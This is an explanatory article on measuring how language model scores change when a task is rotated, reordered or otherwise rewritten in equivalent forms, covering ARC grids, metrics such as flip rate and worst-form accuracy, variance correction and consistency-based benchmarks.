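# How language model performance changes when a task is presented in rotated or otherwise equivalent forms

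## When two forms pose the same task

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and researchers test them on puzzles, games, logic and mathematics. Most such problems can be written in many equivalent ways. Rotating a puzzle board, renaming the points of a network or reordering the premises of an argument leaves the solver with the same problem. A model that solves one version often fails on others, and many studies have measured these differences and investigated their causes.

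In the small puzzle below, 1 marks a filled cell and 0 an empty one. The task is to find the only filled cell that touches no other filled cell, not even at a corner.

```
1 0 0
0 0 1
0 0 1
```

It is in the top left. Now turn the grid 90 degrees clockwise:

```
0 0 1
0 0 0
1 1 0
```

The lone cell is still alone and the other two still touch. Turning a page with the first grid on it would produce the second, though the digits would lie on their sides. But reading each grid row by row from left to right gives 100 001 001 for the first and 001 000 110 for the second.

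A language model that works from text receives its input as tokens, which are single units such as a word, part of a word or a digit. To give it a grid, researchers usually serialise the grid, or turn it into a sequence of symbols, by writing out the cells row by row with a line break after each row. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, wrote colours as digits and fitted the format to each model so that each cell became one token. This takes care because ordinary tokenisers merge some runs of two or three digits into one token and leave others apart. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, prevented this merging by cutting their model's set of tokens from over 120,000 to 64.

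Even with one token per cell, rotating a grid changes how far apart its cells are in the text. In the first grid, one of the two touching cells is directly above the other, so they are four symbols apart in the text, counting the line break. In the second grid, they are next to each other in the text. On a board 30 cells wide, the same rotation would bring together two symbols that had been 31 places apart.

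Much of the evidence on rotated grids comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed as a test of general reasoning. Each task shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to ten colours and up to 30 cells a side, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder edition, but specialised systems now solve most of its tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 contest reached 91.25% on the private tasks.

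### What an equivalent form is

An equivalent form of a task is a version produced by a reversible change that preserves the problem and maps its correct answer in a known way. The surface form is the exact text or image the model receives. The two small grids are equivalent forms of one task with different surface forms.

Franzen and colleagues put the central condition as an equation. Write *p* for a puzzle, *s* for a possible solution and φ for the change. Then φ is valid if, for every puzzle and solution,

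$$P(s \mid p) = P(\phi(s) \mid \phi(p)).$$

*P* is the true probability that *s* is the solution to *p*. The same change is applied to the puzzle and the solution, and the changed *s* must be exactly as likely to be the solution to the changed puzzle as *s* is to the original. If a puzzle has only one right answer, this means that changing that answer gives the right answer to the changed puzzle. For ARC, the changes are rotations, reflections, colour swaps and shuffles of the example pairs. A model's probabilities may not satisfy the equation, and the experiments on equivalent forms measure how far they depart from it.

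The change has to act on the object that the text describes, such as a board or a network. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) note in *Test-Time Symmetrization* that most rewritings of interest are mathematically exact once someone applies them to that object and writes out the result in a fixed way. The change also has to be reversible. Painting every red cell blue may leave a puzzle that looks fine, but nobody could tell afterwards which blue cells had been red. Mathematicians collect reversible changes into groups, in which every change has an inverse, a second change that undoes it (*Data Augmentation*, 2026).

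The rotations and reflections of a square form its dihedral group, which has eight members. Four are rotations, including the one that leaves the square unchanged, and four are reflections. *GC-LIF* (2026), a paper on image recognition, writes the group as D₄, after the four corners, while Franzen and colleagues write it as D₈, after the eight members. Each member gives one orientation of the board, and the orientations of the small puzzle are as follows.

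| Orientation | Rows, from the top | Lone cell |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 / 001 / 001 | top left |
| 90° clockwise | 001 / 000 / 110 | top right |
| 180° | 100 / 100 / 001 | bottom right |
| 270° clockwise | 011 / 000 / 100 | bottom left |
| Mirrored left to right | 001 / 100 / 100 | top right |
| Mirrored top to bottom | 001 / 001 / 100 | bottom left |
| Flipped over the diagonal from top left to bottom right | 100 / 000 / 011 | top left |
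| Flipped over the other diagonal | 110 / 000 / 001 | bottom right |

All eight strings differ, and the half turn is the original text read backwards. Together, the eight strings make up the task's orbit, the set of all its equivalent forms under a chosen set of changes. A symmetric board has a smaller orbit. If only the centre cell is filled, every orientation gives the same text and the orbit has one member. Other orbits are far too large to list in full. As Tahmasebi and Weber point out, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to number the points of a 20-point network.

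Whether the correct answer changes with the board depends on the question. The number of filled cells is three in every orientation, so that answer is invariant. The position of the lone cell moves with the board, so that answer is equivariant. With *x* for the task, *g* for a change and *y* for the correct answer, invariance means *y*(*gx*) = *y*(*x*), and equivariance means *y*(*gx*) = *g y*(*x*). An equivariant answer can still be the same in some forms. For example, flipping the board over the diagonal from top left to bottom right changes the text but leaves the lone cell in its corner. In ARC, the answer is a grid that turns with the examples.

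Before researchers can compare equivariant answers, they have to align them, which means applying the inverse change to the second answer so that both refer to the same orientation. For example, a model might correctly answer "top left" when asked to find the only filled cell in a grid. After a quarter turn clockwise, the correct answer is "top right". Turning that answer a quarter turn anticlockwise gives "top left", so the aligned answers match. If the model instead answers "top left" both times, the same anticlockwise turn changes its second answer to "bottom left", which is empty in the original grid. A researcher who compared the raw answers would score this failure as consistent and the correct pair of answers as inconsistent.

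### Versions that only look equivalent

Plenty of tests change a problem without producing an equivalent form, and their results are easy to run together with the results on rotation.

Paraphrases are probably the most common case. "The box holds up to five balls" and "The box holds five balls" have nearly the same wording but support different conclusions. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026), a theoretical paper, rules out three tests of whether two texts carry the same information: similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that models use to represent meaning), shared vocabulary, and the same label from a language model. A stricter test is whether the same structured record of facts can be recovered from both texts. Reordering the evidence, moving from bullet points to prose, or writing a number in another notation can pass this test. Some paraphrases can too, but someone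 has to check them, because a drop in score on unchecked paraphrases may partly reflect changes in meaning.

Changing the numbers in a word problem usually makes it a different problem. Turning 17 − 5 into 23 − 9 keeps the template, but the second subtraction needs a borrow and the first does not. The old answer, 12, also can't be converted into the new one without doing the new subtraction. Tahmasebi and Weber include changed names and numbers in a list of "semantically neutral rewritings". That description fits renaming Alice as Maria throughout a problem, but it usually doesn't fit changing how many apples she has.

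*IsoSci* (2026) extends the idea to pairs of science problems from different fields, which it calls isomorphic. The two problems require no facts in common, but their facts correspond one to one, and replacing each fact with its counterpart turns one solution procedure into the other. For example, one problem might need the ideal gas law and the other the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, with both solved by recalling a formula, substituting values and calculating. Such pairs are a good way to separate reasoning from knowledge, but a model can know one law and not the other, so a difference in score within a pair is not by itself evidence of sensitivity to form.

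Changing the rules can change a task while leaving its text almost the same. In ordinary arithmetic, 48 + 5 is 53, but with an added instruction that all numbers are in base nine, the answer is 54. Rotation does nearly the reverse, because it moves the symbols without changing the problem.

Harder versions of a task can be mistaken for equivalent forms, mainly because they can share a format. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same pairs of coloured grids as the first edition, but many of its tasks combine several rules that interact. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model at its medium setting scored 53.0% on the first edition and 3.0% on the second. Because the two editions contain different problems, this 50-point drop is not an estimate of how much o3's score would fall if the original tasks were rotated.

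### Hard cases

Rules that name a direction complicate the definition of an equivalent form. Chollet and colleagues give "objects fall down" as a typical rule from the first ARC. If such a task is rotated a quarter turn clockwise, the objects slide left. The rotated task is still equivalent if every example grid is rotated too, because the solver infers the rule from the examples, which now show leftward motion. But if the prompt says in words that objects fall down, rotating the grids makes them conflict with the stated rule, and the task is equivalent only if the instruction also changes to "objects slide left". Chess has the same limitation, since pawns advance in one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board.

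Boards that contain writing are harder to transform without changing the task. Rotating a text grid moves a 6 without changing it, but a half turn of an image makes the 6 a 9, and mirroring the image makes a *b* a *d*. If the task is to add the numbers, the rotated image may have a different answer from the original. In a crossword, a quarter turn clockwise also makes the across words run down and the down words run from right to left. The two forms can be kept equivalent by rotating the positions while keeping the characters upright, or by telling the solver which way to read, but the description of the change should state which method was used.

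*GC-LIF* offers some evidence that mirroring makes writing harder to recognize than it does other pictures, though it tested small image classifiers, not language models. When the test images included mirrored as well as rotated ones, networks without built-in symmetry lost a further 0.1 to 6.8 percentage points on sets of digits and characters. They lost at most 0.61 points on CIFAR, a set of small photographs that look much the same in a mirror.

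The last case is a cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "ADD TWO AND SIX" becomes "BEE UXP BOE TJY". The change is reversible, the sum is the same, and the correct answer, "EIGHT", becomes "FJHIU". The two forms therefore pose the same task, at least if the prompt includes the key. Without the key, the experimenter can still reverse the change, but the solver must first break the code, so it seems fairer to call this a different task that contains the original. Even with the key, the solver has to decode 12 letters before it can add two numbers. Mathematics problems written in a text cipher require much more decoding.

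### Equal problems, unequal effort

The definition deliberately leaves out how much work a form takes, because effort depends on who is solving the problem. The cipher shows that a form can be logically equivalent to the original and still be much harder to work with.

People's performance also depends on how a task is presented. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that students often succeed or fail at a problem because of its presentation, even when the underlying mathematics is identical. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues found a similar effect with a simple platform game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built versions with the same underlying structure and recruited 120 people for each. Players took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original, but close to 3 minutes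 to finish a version rotated by 90 degrees, in which things fell sideways.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests why people played the turned game more slowly. Dubey and colleagues redrew another game with unfamiliar textures, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder, and people took about twice as long. A learning algorithm that started with no knowledge of ladders needed roughly four million actions with either set of textures. This is only one algorithm on one game, but it fits the idea that a form is harder when it clashes with what the solver already expects. If so, slower play on the turned game doesn't prove that people don't understand falling.

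A language model's performance can depend on the form of the tasks it was trained on. In *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on grids written row by row, and it solved 21.7% of the evaluation tasks. When they combined its results on row-by-row and column-by-column versions of the same puzzles, it solved none. They attribute this to the row-by-row training, which is plausible, but they also suspect that their strict output format checks rejected some valid answers, so the change of form may not explain the whole drop.

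The order in which a model writes its answer can also make one form harder than another. A model normally produces its answer one token at a time, and what it has already written constrains what follows. Franzen and colleagues observe that in a Sudoku, the model may have to solve the entire puzzle internally before it can fill in the first cell. Rotating the board puts a different cell first, perhaps one that follows immediately from the clues. In that case, the model can fill in an easy cell before a hard one, even though the solution is the same apart from the rotation.

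A lower score on an equivalent form therefore has at least two possible explanations. The model may have relied on the familiar text without understanding the problem, or it may have understood the problem but made a mistake in the extra work the new form requires. Rotated text grids make these explanations comparatively easy to separate, because every symbol keeps its meaning and the model has nothing to decode. However, rotation still moves neighbouring cells apart in the text and changes which part of the answer the model must write first.

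## Measuring how much the form matters

In an invented example, a model attempts 100 puzzles as first written and again after a quarter turn. It solves 48 puzzles in both forms, 12 only in the original form, 2 only in the turned form and 38 in neither. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, but those two percentages alone don't show that 14 puzzles changed between right and wrong.

### Gaps, flips and worst cases

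Write *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) for the chance that a model solves form *g* of task *x* in one attempt, and *N* for the number of tasks. The form gap between forms *g* and *h* is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{form gap}(g,h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\big[p_g(x)-p_h(x)\big].$$

The form gap measures how much better the model does overall on one form than on another. In the invented test, it is 10 percentage points. Gains on some puzzles cancel losses on others, so a model that solved 12 puzzles only in the original form and a different 12 only in the turned form would have a form gap of zero.

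The flip rate is the share of tasks on which the aligned answer changes. If *a*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) is the model's answer to form *g*, then *g*⁻¹*a*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) is that answer mapped back to the original, and

$$\text{flip rate}(g,h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}\big[g^{-1}a_g(x)\neq h^{-1}a_h(x)\big],$$

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This measures how often the choice of form changes the result that a user gets. The flip rate in the invented test is at least 14%. It could be as high as 52%, because the model may have given two different wrong answers to each of the 38 puzzles it never solved. Nobody needs to know the correct answers to compute a flip rate, which makes it useful on unsolved problems, but a model that is wrong in the same way every time has a flip rate of zero.

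Worst-form accuracy takes the hardest form of each task:

$$\text{worst-form accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_g\, p_g(x).$$

Worst-form accuracy describes what to expect if every task arrives in the form the model handles worst. A more lenient version scores each orientation over the whole benchmark and reports the lowest score. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if a benchmark has two puzzles and a model fails one only when it is upside down and the other only when it is mirrored, its lowest orientation score is 50%, but its worst-form accuracy is zero.

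The last measure is the share of tasks solved in every form. With *c*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) equal to 1 if the model's attempt at form *g* succeeds and 0 if it fails,

$$\text{all-forms accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \prod_g c_g(x).$$

All-forms accuracy, the share of tasks the model handled without a single failure, is 48% in the invented test. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, all-forms accuracy equals worst-form accuracy. If its answers vary between attempts, all-forms accuracy is usually lower, because every extra form is another chance to fail. All four measures need a rule for missing answers, because dropping them can distort an average.

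### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models attempt a single puzzle in its eight orientations. The uneven model always solves the original and solves each of the other seven orientations 40% of the time. The even model solves every orientation 47.5% of the time. Both have a mean accuracy of 47.5%, since (1 + 7 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.475, but they differ on every other measure.

| Measure | Uneven model | Even model |
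|---|---|---|
| Mean over eight orientations | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Form gap, original against the other seven | 60 points | 0 points |
| Flip rate, original against one other orientation | 60% | 49.9% to 77.4% |
| Worst-form accuracy | 40% | 47.5% |
| Chance of solving all eight, one attempt each | 0.16% | 0.26% |

A test that used only the original form would put the uneven model 52.5 points ahead, but the worst-form and all-forms measures put it behind.

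The flip rates are harder to interpret because a model can change its answer for reasons other than orientation. Orientation makes no difference to the even model, yet it changes its answer 49.9% of the time if it always makes the same mistake and 77.4% of the time if it never makes the same mistake twice. It would change its answer just as often if given the original puzzle twice.

For changes between right and wrong, simple algebra separates the two causes. The chance that one attempt succeeds and the other fails is

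$$p_g(1-p_h)+p_h(1-p_g)=\big[p_g(1-p_g)+p_h(1-p_h)\big]+(p_g-p_h)^2.$$

The part in square brackets is how often we would expect the answer to change if the same form were repeated, averaged over the two forms. Only the squared difference comes from the change of form. For the uneven model, 24 points of the 60% come from repetition and 36 from the change of form. For the even model, all 49.9 points come from repetition. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measurement of how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

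### Separating form from chance

The same separation works over all the forms at once. Choose one of a puzzle's *m* forms at random, let the model attempt it once, and score the result 1 or 0. With *p̄* for the mean chance of success over the forms, the variance of that score is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_g p_g(1-p_g)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_g (p_g-\bar p)^2}_{\text{form}}.$$

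Both invented models have a total variance of 0.249. In the uneven model, chance accounts for 0.210 of this and form for 0.039, or about 16% of the total. In the even model, chance accounts for all of it.

The effect of form can be measured using the law of total variance, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied to ordinary benchmarks. Miller separates the variance among questions, which differ in difficulty, from the variance among a model's answers to one question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and counts prompt formatting as a possible source of prediction noise. Measuring the effect of form requires separating it from the rest of the noise, which gives three parts: variance among tasks, among forms of a task, and among attempts at a form.

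The difficulty is that nobody observes *p*<sub>g</sub> directly. Researchers estimate it from *K* attempts at each form, and chance makes those estimates differ even when the true values are equal. If *V* is the true form variance and *M* is the chance variance from the formula above, the form variance that a researcher should expect to see is

$$V+\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)\frac{M}{K}.$$

The even model's true form variance *V* is zero, but its apparent form variance averages 0.218 with one attempt at each of the eight orientations, 0.044 with five, and 0.004 with 50. The five-attempt average is higher than the uneven model's true value, so five attempts per orientation can make a model look sensitive to orientation when it performs equally well at all eight.

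Researchers usually estimate the excess and subtract it. If *p̂*<sub>g</sub> is the observed success rate on form *g*, the amount to subtract is (1 − 1/*m*) times the average of *p̂*<sub>g</sub>(1 − *p̂*<sub>g</sub>)/(*K* − 1). This requires at least two attempts per form, since one attempt can't show how much repeated attempts vary. The corrected figure for a single puzzle is often still inaccurate and may be negative, but the errors tend to cancel in an average over many puzzles.

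Small samples distort worst-form accuracy more, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually low partly by chance. The even model's true worst-form accuracy is 47.5%, but with five attempts at each orientation, the lowest of the eight observed rates would average about 17%.

Some tasks don't require sampling. If the model answers with a single token and no written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct token, which is *p*<sub>g</sub> itself.

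Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, because this can turn variance among answers to the same question into variance among questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, with the chances of a correct answer spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the variance among questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

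The same thing can happen between forms. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no puzzle with probability 0.51 in one orientation and 0.49 in another. At temperature zero, this difference of two percentage points makes the model always right in the first orientation and always wrong in the second. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, are consistent with this effect. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 left the total noise in comparisons between models about the same, but its main source shifted from variation among answers to variation among questions. A flip rate measured at temperature zero correctly describes the model at that setting, but it is a poor guide to the size of the underlying difference between forms.

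### Eight forms are not eight puzzles

Testing 100 puzzles in eight orientations produces 800 answers, and it is easy to compute error bars as if they came from 800 separate puzzles. They usually don't carry that much information, because a puzzle that is hard one way up tends to be hard the other way up too. If *σ*² is the variance of a single score and *ρ* is the average correlation between scores on two forms of the same puzzle, the standard error of the overall accuracy is

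$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{Nm}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}.$$

At an accuracy near 50%, 800 independent answers would give a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If every puzzle had the same result in all eight orientations, the standard error would be 5 points, the same as for 100 independent answers. The standard error for real results lies between these two values.

The equation is a special case, for groups of equal size, of the clustered standard error that Miller recommends whenever questions come in related groups. One of Miller's examples, MGSM, is close to a test of equivalent forms because it has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations raised it to 1.62, or 1.88 times as large. By the equation above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28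 between two translations of one problem. The correlation might be higher or lower for rotated puzzles, and a study with results for each puzzle can compute it.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Wang points out that considering only prediction noise is enough when the goal is to measure performance on a particular set of questions, such as a published driving test. Most benchmarks are meant to represent a wider population of problems, and neither extra orientations nor extra attempts increase the number of problems sampled. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and answering it six times cuts it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

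Testing a model on the same puzzles in both forms allows a more precise estimate of the form gap. Miller and Wang both recommend comparing two models question by question, so that differences in difficulty cancel, and the same method works for one model on two forms. In the invented test that opened this section, the model scored 60% on one form and 50% on the other. If these scores came from unrelated sets of puzzles, the standard error of the difference would be 7 points, and a gap of 10 could easily be luck. But 86 of the 100 puzzles had the same result in both forms. Calculating the standard error from the 12 losses and two gains reduces it to 3.6 points and gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 17 points.

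According to Wang, two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach the conventional 5% significance threshold. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A 5-point gap between forms on a benchmark of that size, with one attempt per form, would therefore be weak evidence that the form matters.

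### Benchmarks that require every version to be right

Several benchmarks build this strictness into their main score. An early one, *BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023), uses lateral-thinking riddles. One riddle asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Friday, stay two days and ride out on Wednesday. The answer is that his horse is named Wednesday. Since the 373 riddles came from public websites, a model might have memorised the answers, so Jiang and colleagues added two rewrites of each. A "semantic reconstruction" rephrases the question and keeps the answer options. A "context reconstruction" moves the trick to a new setting, in this case a pilot whose aeroplane is named Tuesday.

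Group accuracy on BRAINTEASER gives credit only if the model solves both the original riddle and its rewrites. The models of 2023 were well behind people on single riddles, and the gap grew when Jiang and colleagues required consistency. But only the rephrased riddle comes close to being an equivalent form. The pilot riddle has a different answer, and no fixed rule would turn "his horse is named Wednesday" into that answer, so a model that fails it may just have failed a new riddle.

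*MMBench* (2023), a set of multiple-choice questions about images, makes a change much closer to a rotation. Its scoring method, CircularEval, poses a question with four options four times. After each pass, the options move up one place and the top one goes to the bottom, so the correct option appears once under each letter. The model gets credit only if it is right all four times. In one example, the question is how many apples are in a picture, and the correct letter moves from A to D to C to B. The model answers B on the third pass instead of C, so it fails the question.

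These shifts produce equivalent forms as long as no option refers to the others. BRAINTEASER's riddles would not meet this condition, because each includes the option "None of the above", which makes no sense at the top of a list.

CircularEval is very effective against guessing. A model that always answers "B" scores about 25% on ordinary four-option questions and 0% under CircularEval, and random guessing drops from 25% to 0.4%. OpenFlamingo v2, a weak model of the time, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%. GPT-4v fell from 85.1% to 74.3% and InternLM-XComposer2 from 83.8% to 79.1%, which put InternLM-XComposer2 ahead. These drops don't isolate the effect of option order, because *MMBench* compares one attempt with up to four. If a model's answers are at all random, its score would fall somewhat even if the options never moved. Four attempts with the options in a fixed order would control for this.

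Strict scores, which require a right answer on every version, also depend on the number of versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly gets all four versions of a question right 81% of the time, but all seven versions only 70% of the time. Strict scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of versions and attempts. Because of this problem, *MangaUB* (2024), a test of understanding comics with up to seven options per question, added a score based on the most common answer across the shifted versions.

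Scoring every shifted version as a separate question is less strict but can distort the score in a different way. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) tried this and found that the score sometimes rose above the ordinary one, because questions with more options counted more often and some of them were easier. Averaging within each question first would weight every question equally. The paper also found that ordinary and strict scoring ranked models in broadly the same order, and concluded that ordinary scoring is enough for a fair comparison. That seems reasonable for ranking models, with the exceptions that *MMBench* shows, but a ranking doesn't measure how often a given model fails when the form changes.

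The most recent example is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions, published in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, with tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, family pass⁴. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a family counts only if the model attempts each of its four prompts four times and gets all 16 answers right. On this measure, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 reached 18.6%.

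The fall from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than chance would produce if errors were spread evenly, even though it may look like evidence of inconsistency. A model that answered each prompt correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 97.8% on single attempts, the same calculation gives 70%, but its actual score is 92.4%. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families, and the best models handle most families very reliably.

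Family pass⁴ cannot show whether the failures in those families depend on the version of the question. A model that always solves three prompts in a family and always fails the fourth gets no credit, while a model that solves each of the four prompts 75% of the time gets credit only 1% of the time. Their scores are almost the same, although only the first model's failures depend on the version. Comparing the success rates of individual prompts within each family would distinguish the two cases.

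Even then, the differences would not be form gaps in the strict sense. Kelly and colleagues call the prompts "closely related variants", and according to Faisal the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A picture with different mugs can have a different correct count and be harder to see clearly, and visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The original prompt in each family also had to cause at least one error in a panel of earlier models. Prompts chosen this way tend to be harder than their variants, so a model could do better on the variants for that reason alone.

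*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the confidence intervals come from resampling whole families 10,000 times, which avoids treating 544 related prompts as independent. With 136 families, a score near 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between the leading models are uncertain. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt at the original prompts, and that each prompt stayed in the test if at least three of four raters got it right.

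## Rotation-averaged scores

Strict scores measure a model's worst-case performance. To estimate its typical performance, a researcher can run every form of the task and average. Averaging can mean either scoring each form separately and averaging the scores, or combining the answers from all forms and scoring the combined answer. The second method can give a much higher score for the same model.

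### Averaging results and combining answers

The rotation-averaged score is the mean accuracy over all the rotated forms of each task, here with reflections included. With *m* forms of each of *N* tasks, and *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) again for the chance that the model solves form *g* of task *x*,

$$\text{rotation-averaged score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\frac{1}{m}\sum_g p_g(x).$$

A model that solves five of a puzzle's eight orientations earns five eighths of a point for that puzzle.

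The aligned vote maps each answer back to the original form, takes the most common one and marks it right or wrong once. If *a*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) is the answer to form *g* and *y*(*x*) is the correct answer to the original,

$$\hat a(x)=\arg\max_z\sum_g\mathbf 1\big[g^{-1}a_g(x)=z\big],\qquad \text{vote score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\mathbf 1\big[\hat a(x)=y(x)\big].$$

An example is the small puzzle with one lone cell and two touching cells, given to a hypothetical model that always names the first filled cell it reads.

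| Orientation | Model's answer | Aligned answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | top left | top left | right |
| 90° clockwise | top right | top left | right |
| 180° | top left | bottom right | wrong |
| 270° clockwise | top middle | middle right | wrong |
| Mirrored left to right | top right | top left | right |
| Mirrored top to bottom | top right | bottom right | wrong |
| Flipped over the diagonal from top left to bottom right | top left | top left | right |
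| Flipped over the other diagonal | top left | bottom right | wrong |

The model solves four of the eight orientations, so its rotation-averaged score is 50%. In the aligned vote, top left gets four votes, bottom right three and middle right one, so the vote scores 100%, even though the model never checked which cells touch. A count of the raw answers would also put top left first, but only by luck. If the puzzle had originally been presented upside down, the same eight prompts would have produced the same raw answers, so the count would still have put top left first, but the correct answer would have been bottom right.

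How much a vote helps depends largely on whether the wrong answers are the same. The "even" model of the previous section solved each orientation 47.5% of the time. If the puzzle has only two possible answers, a vote over the model's eight attempts is right 44.5% of the time, slightly less often than a single attempt. If the model never gives the same wrong answer twice, the vote is right about 96% of the time. The rotation-averaged score is 47.5% in both cases.

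The average therefore estimates what a user gets from one call to the model, while the vote score measures a larger system of eight calls and a program that rotates the boards and reverses the rotation in the answers. Some ARC solvers are systems of this kind. The method also works outside language models. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that using nine copies of each Sudoku with the digits relabelled raised a small puzzle-solving network's exact accuracy by 18.2%, even though its training had already included transformed puzzles.

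### Running all eight orientations

A square puzzle has few enough orientations to run them all.

1. Check that neither the instructions nor the rules of the puzzle name a direction. If they do, change those words along with the board.
2. Apply each of the eight changes to the stored grid, including any example grids, and write out every result in the same format.
3. Give the model each version in a fresh conversation, with the same settings and the same number of attempts.
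4. Compare each answer with the correct answer for that orientation. Average the results within each puzzle, then over the puzzles. This gives the rotation-averaged score.
5. For the aligned vote, apply the inverse change to each answer. A half turn or a reflection is its own inverse. Count the aligned answers, break ties by a rule chosen in advance, and score the winner.
6. Run the original orientation eight times as well and take a vote over those answers. Without this control, nobody can tell whether a better vote came from the new orientations or just from more attempts.

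Symmetric boards need no special treatment. Some of their eight texts coincide, but every distinct text appears equally often, so the duplicates make some calls redundant without changing the average. Publishing the range along with the mean also helps. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard*, for example, lists average, minimum and maximum accuracy over its experiments, some of which reorder the answer choices.

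Most families of forms are too large to run in full, so researchers have to sample them. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, worked out the best way to do this for programs that repair software. They rewrote the surrounding code at random without changing its behaviour, and ran each agent once on each of 20 versions. One run says little about one version, but the average over versions is still unbiased. For a single task, let *V* be the variance between forms and *M* the average chance variance within a form. With *J* random forms and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the estimated average is

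$$\frac{V}{J}+\frac{M}{JK}.$$

For a fixed total of *JK* calls, the second part is constant and the first is smallest when *K* is 1, so using each call on a new form gives the most precise estimate of the average. But measuring form variance requires at least two attempts per form, so a researcher has to decide which quantity matters more. When all eight orientations are run equally often, the first part disappears because the orientations are not chosen at random.

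Averaging scores over several wordings doesn't have to take more prompts than an ordinary benchmark run. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested more than 20 models on reworded questions from six benchmarks. Testing two wordings of half the questions takes as many prompts as testing one wording of all of them. On five of the benchmarks, this method estimated the average score across wordings about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates ordinary accuracy.

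### What the average removes and what it leaves

Averaging a model's scores over equivalent wordings mainly removes the luck of a single presentation. For the median model that Faghih and colleagues tested, the result on the benchmark's own wording contradicted the result on most equivalent wordings for 15.3% of questions in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 11.3% in MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. In some of these cases the model answered the original wording correctly but failed most of the others, and in the rest it did the reverse. A single wording is therefore a poor guide to which questions a model can answer. It is less of a problem for ranking models, because ordinary accuracy and the average over wordings put them in almost the same order, presumably because good and bad luck largely cancel over hundreds of questions.

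Averaging over rotations doesn't remove errors that are common to all the forms. A puzzle that is too hard for the model is too hard in every orientation. If the model loses its place in rows of 30 symbols, it does so on every large board, and if it prefers "yes" to "no", it still does after rotation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for evaluations in general. Averaging reduces the random variation from questions, prompt variants and repeated runs, but not the effects of the model, the temperature or the scoring method as long as these stay fixed. For example, a scoring program that rejects correct grids because of an extra space will reject them in all eight orientations.

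A rotation-averaged score depends on which forms are included, so it isn't simply the model's true ability. A model that solves every rotation but no reflections scores 100% over the four rotations and 50% over all eight orientations. The score also depends on how the forms are weighted. People rarely present puzzles upside down, so a user's experience may be closer to the score on the original orientation than to an equally weighted average. Mahmud and colleagues likewise state that their own estimates hold for the distribution of variants they chose, not for whatever code an agent may meet in practice.

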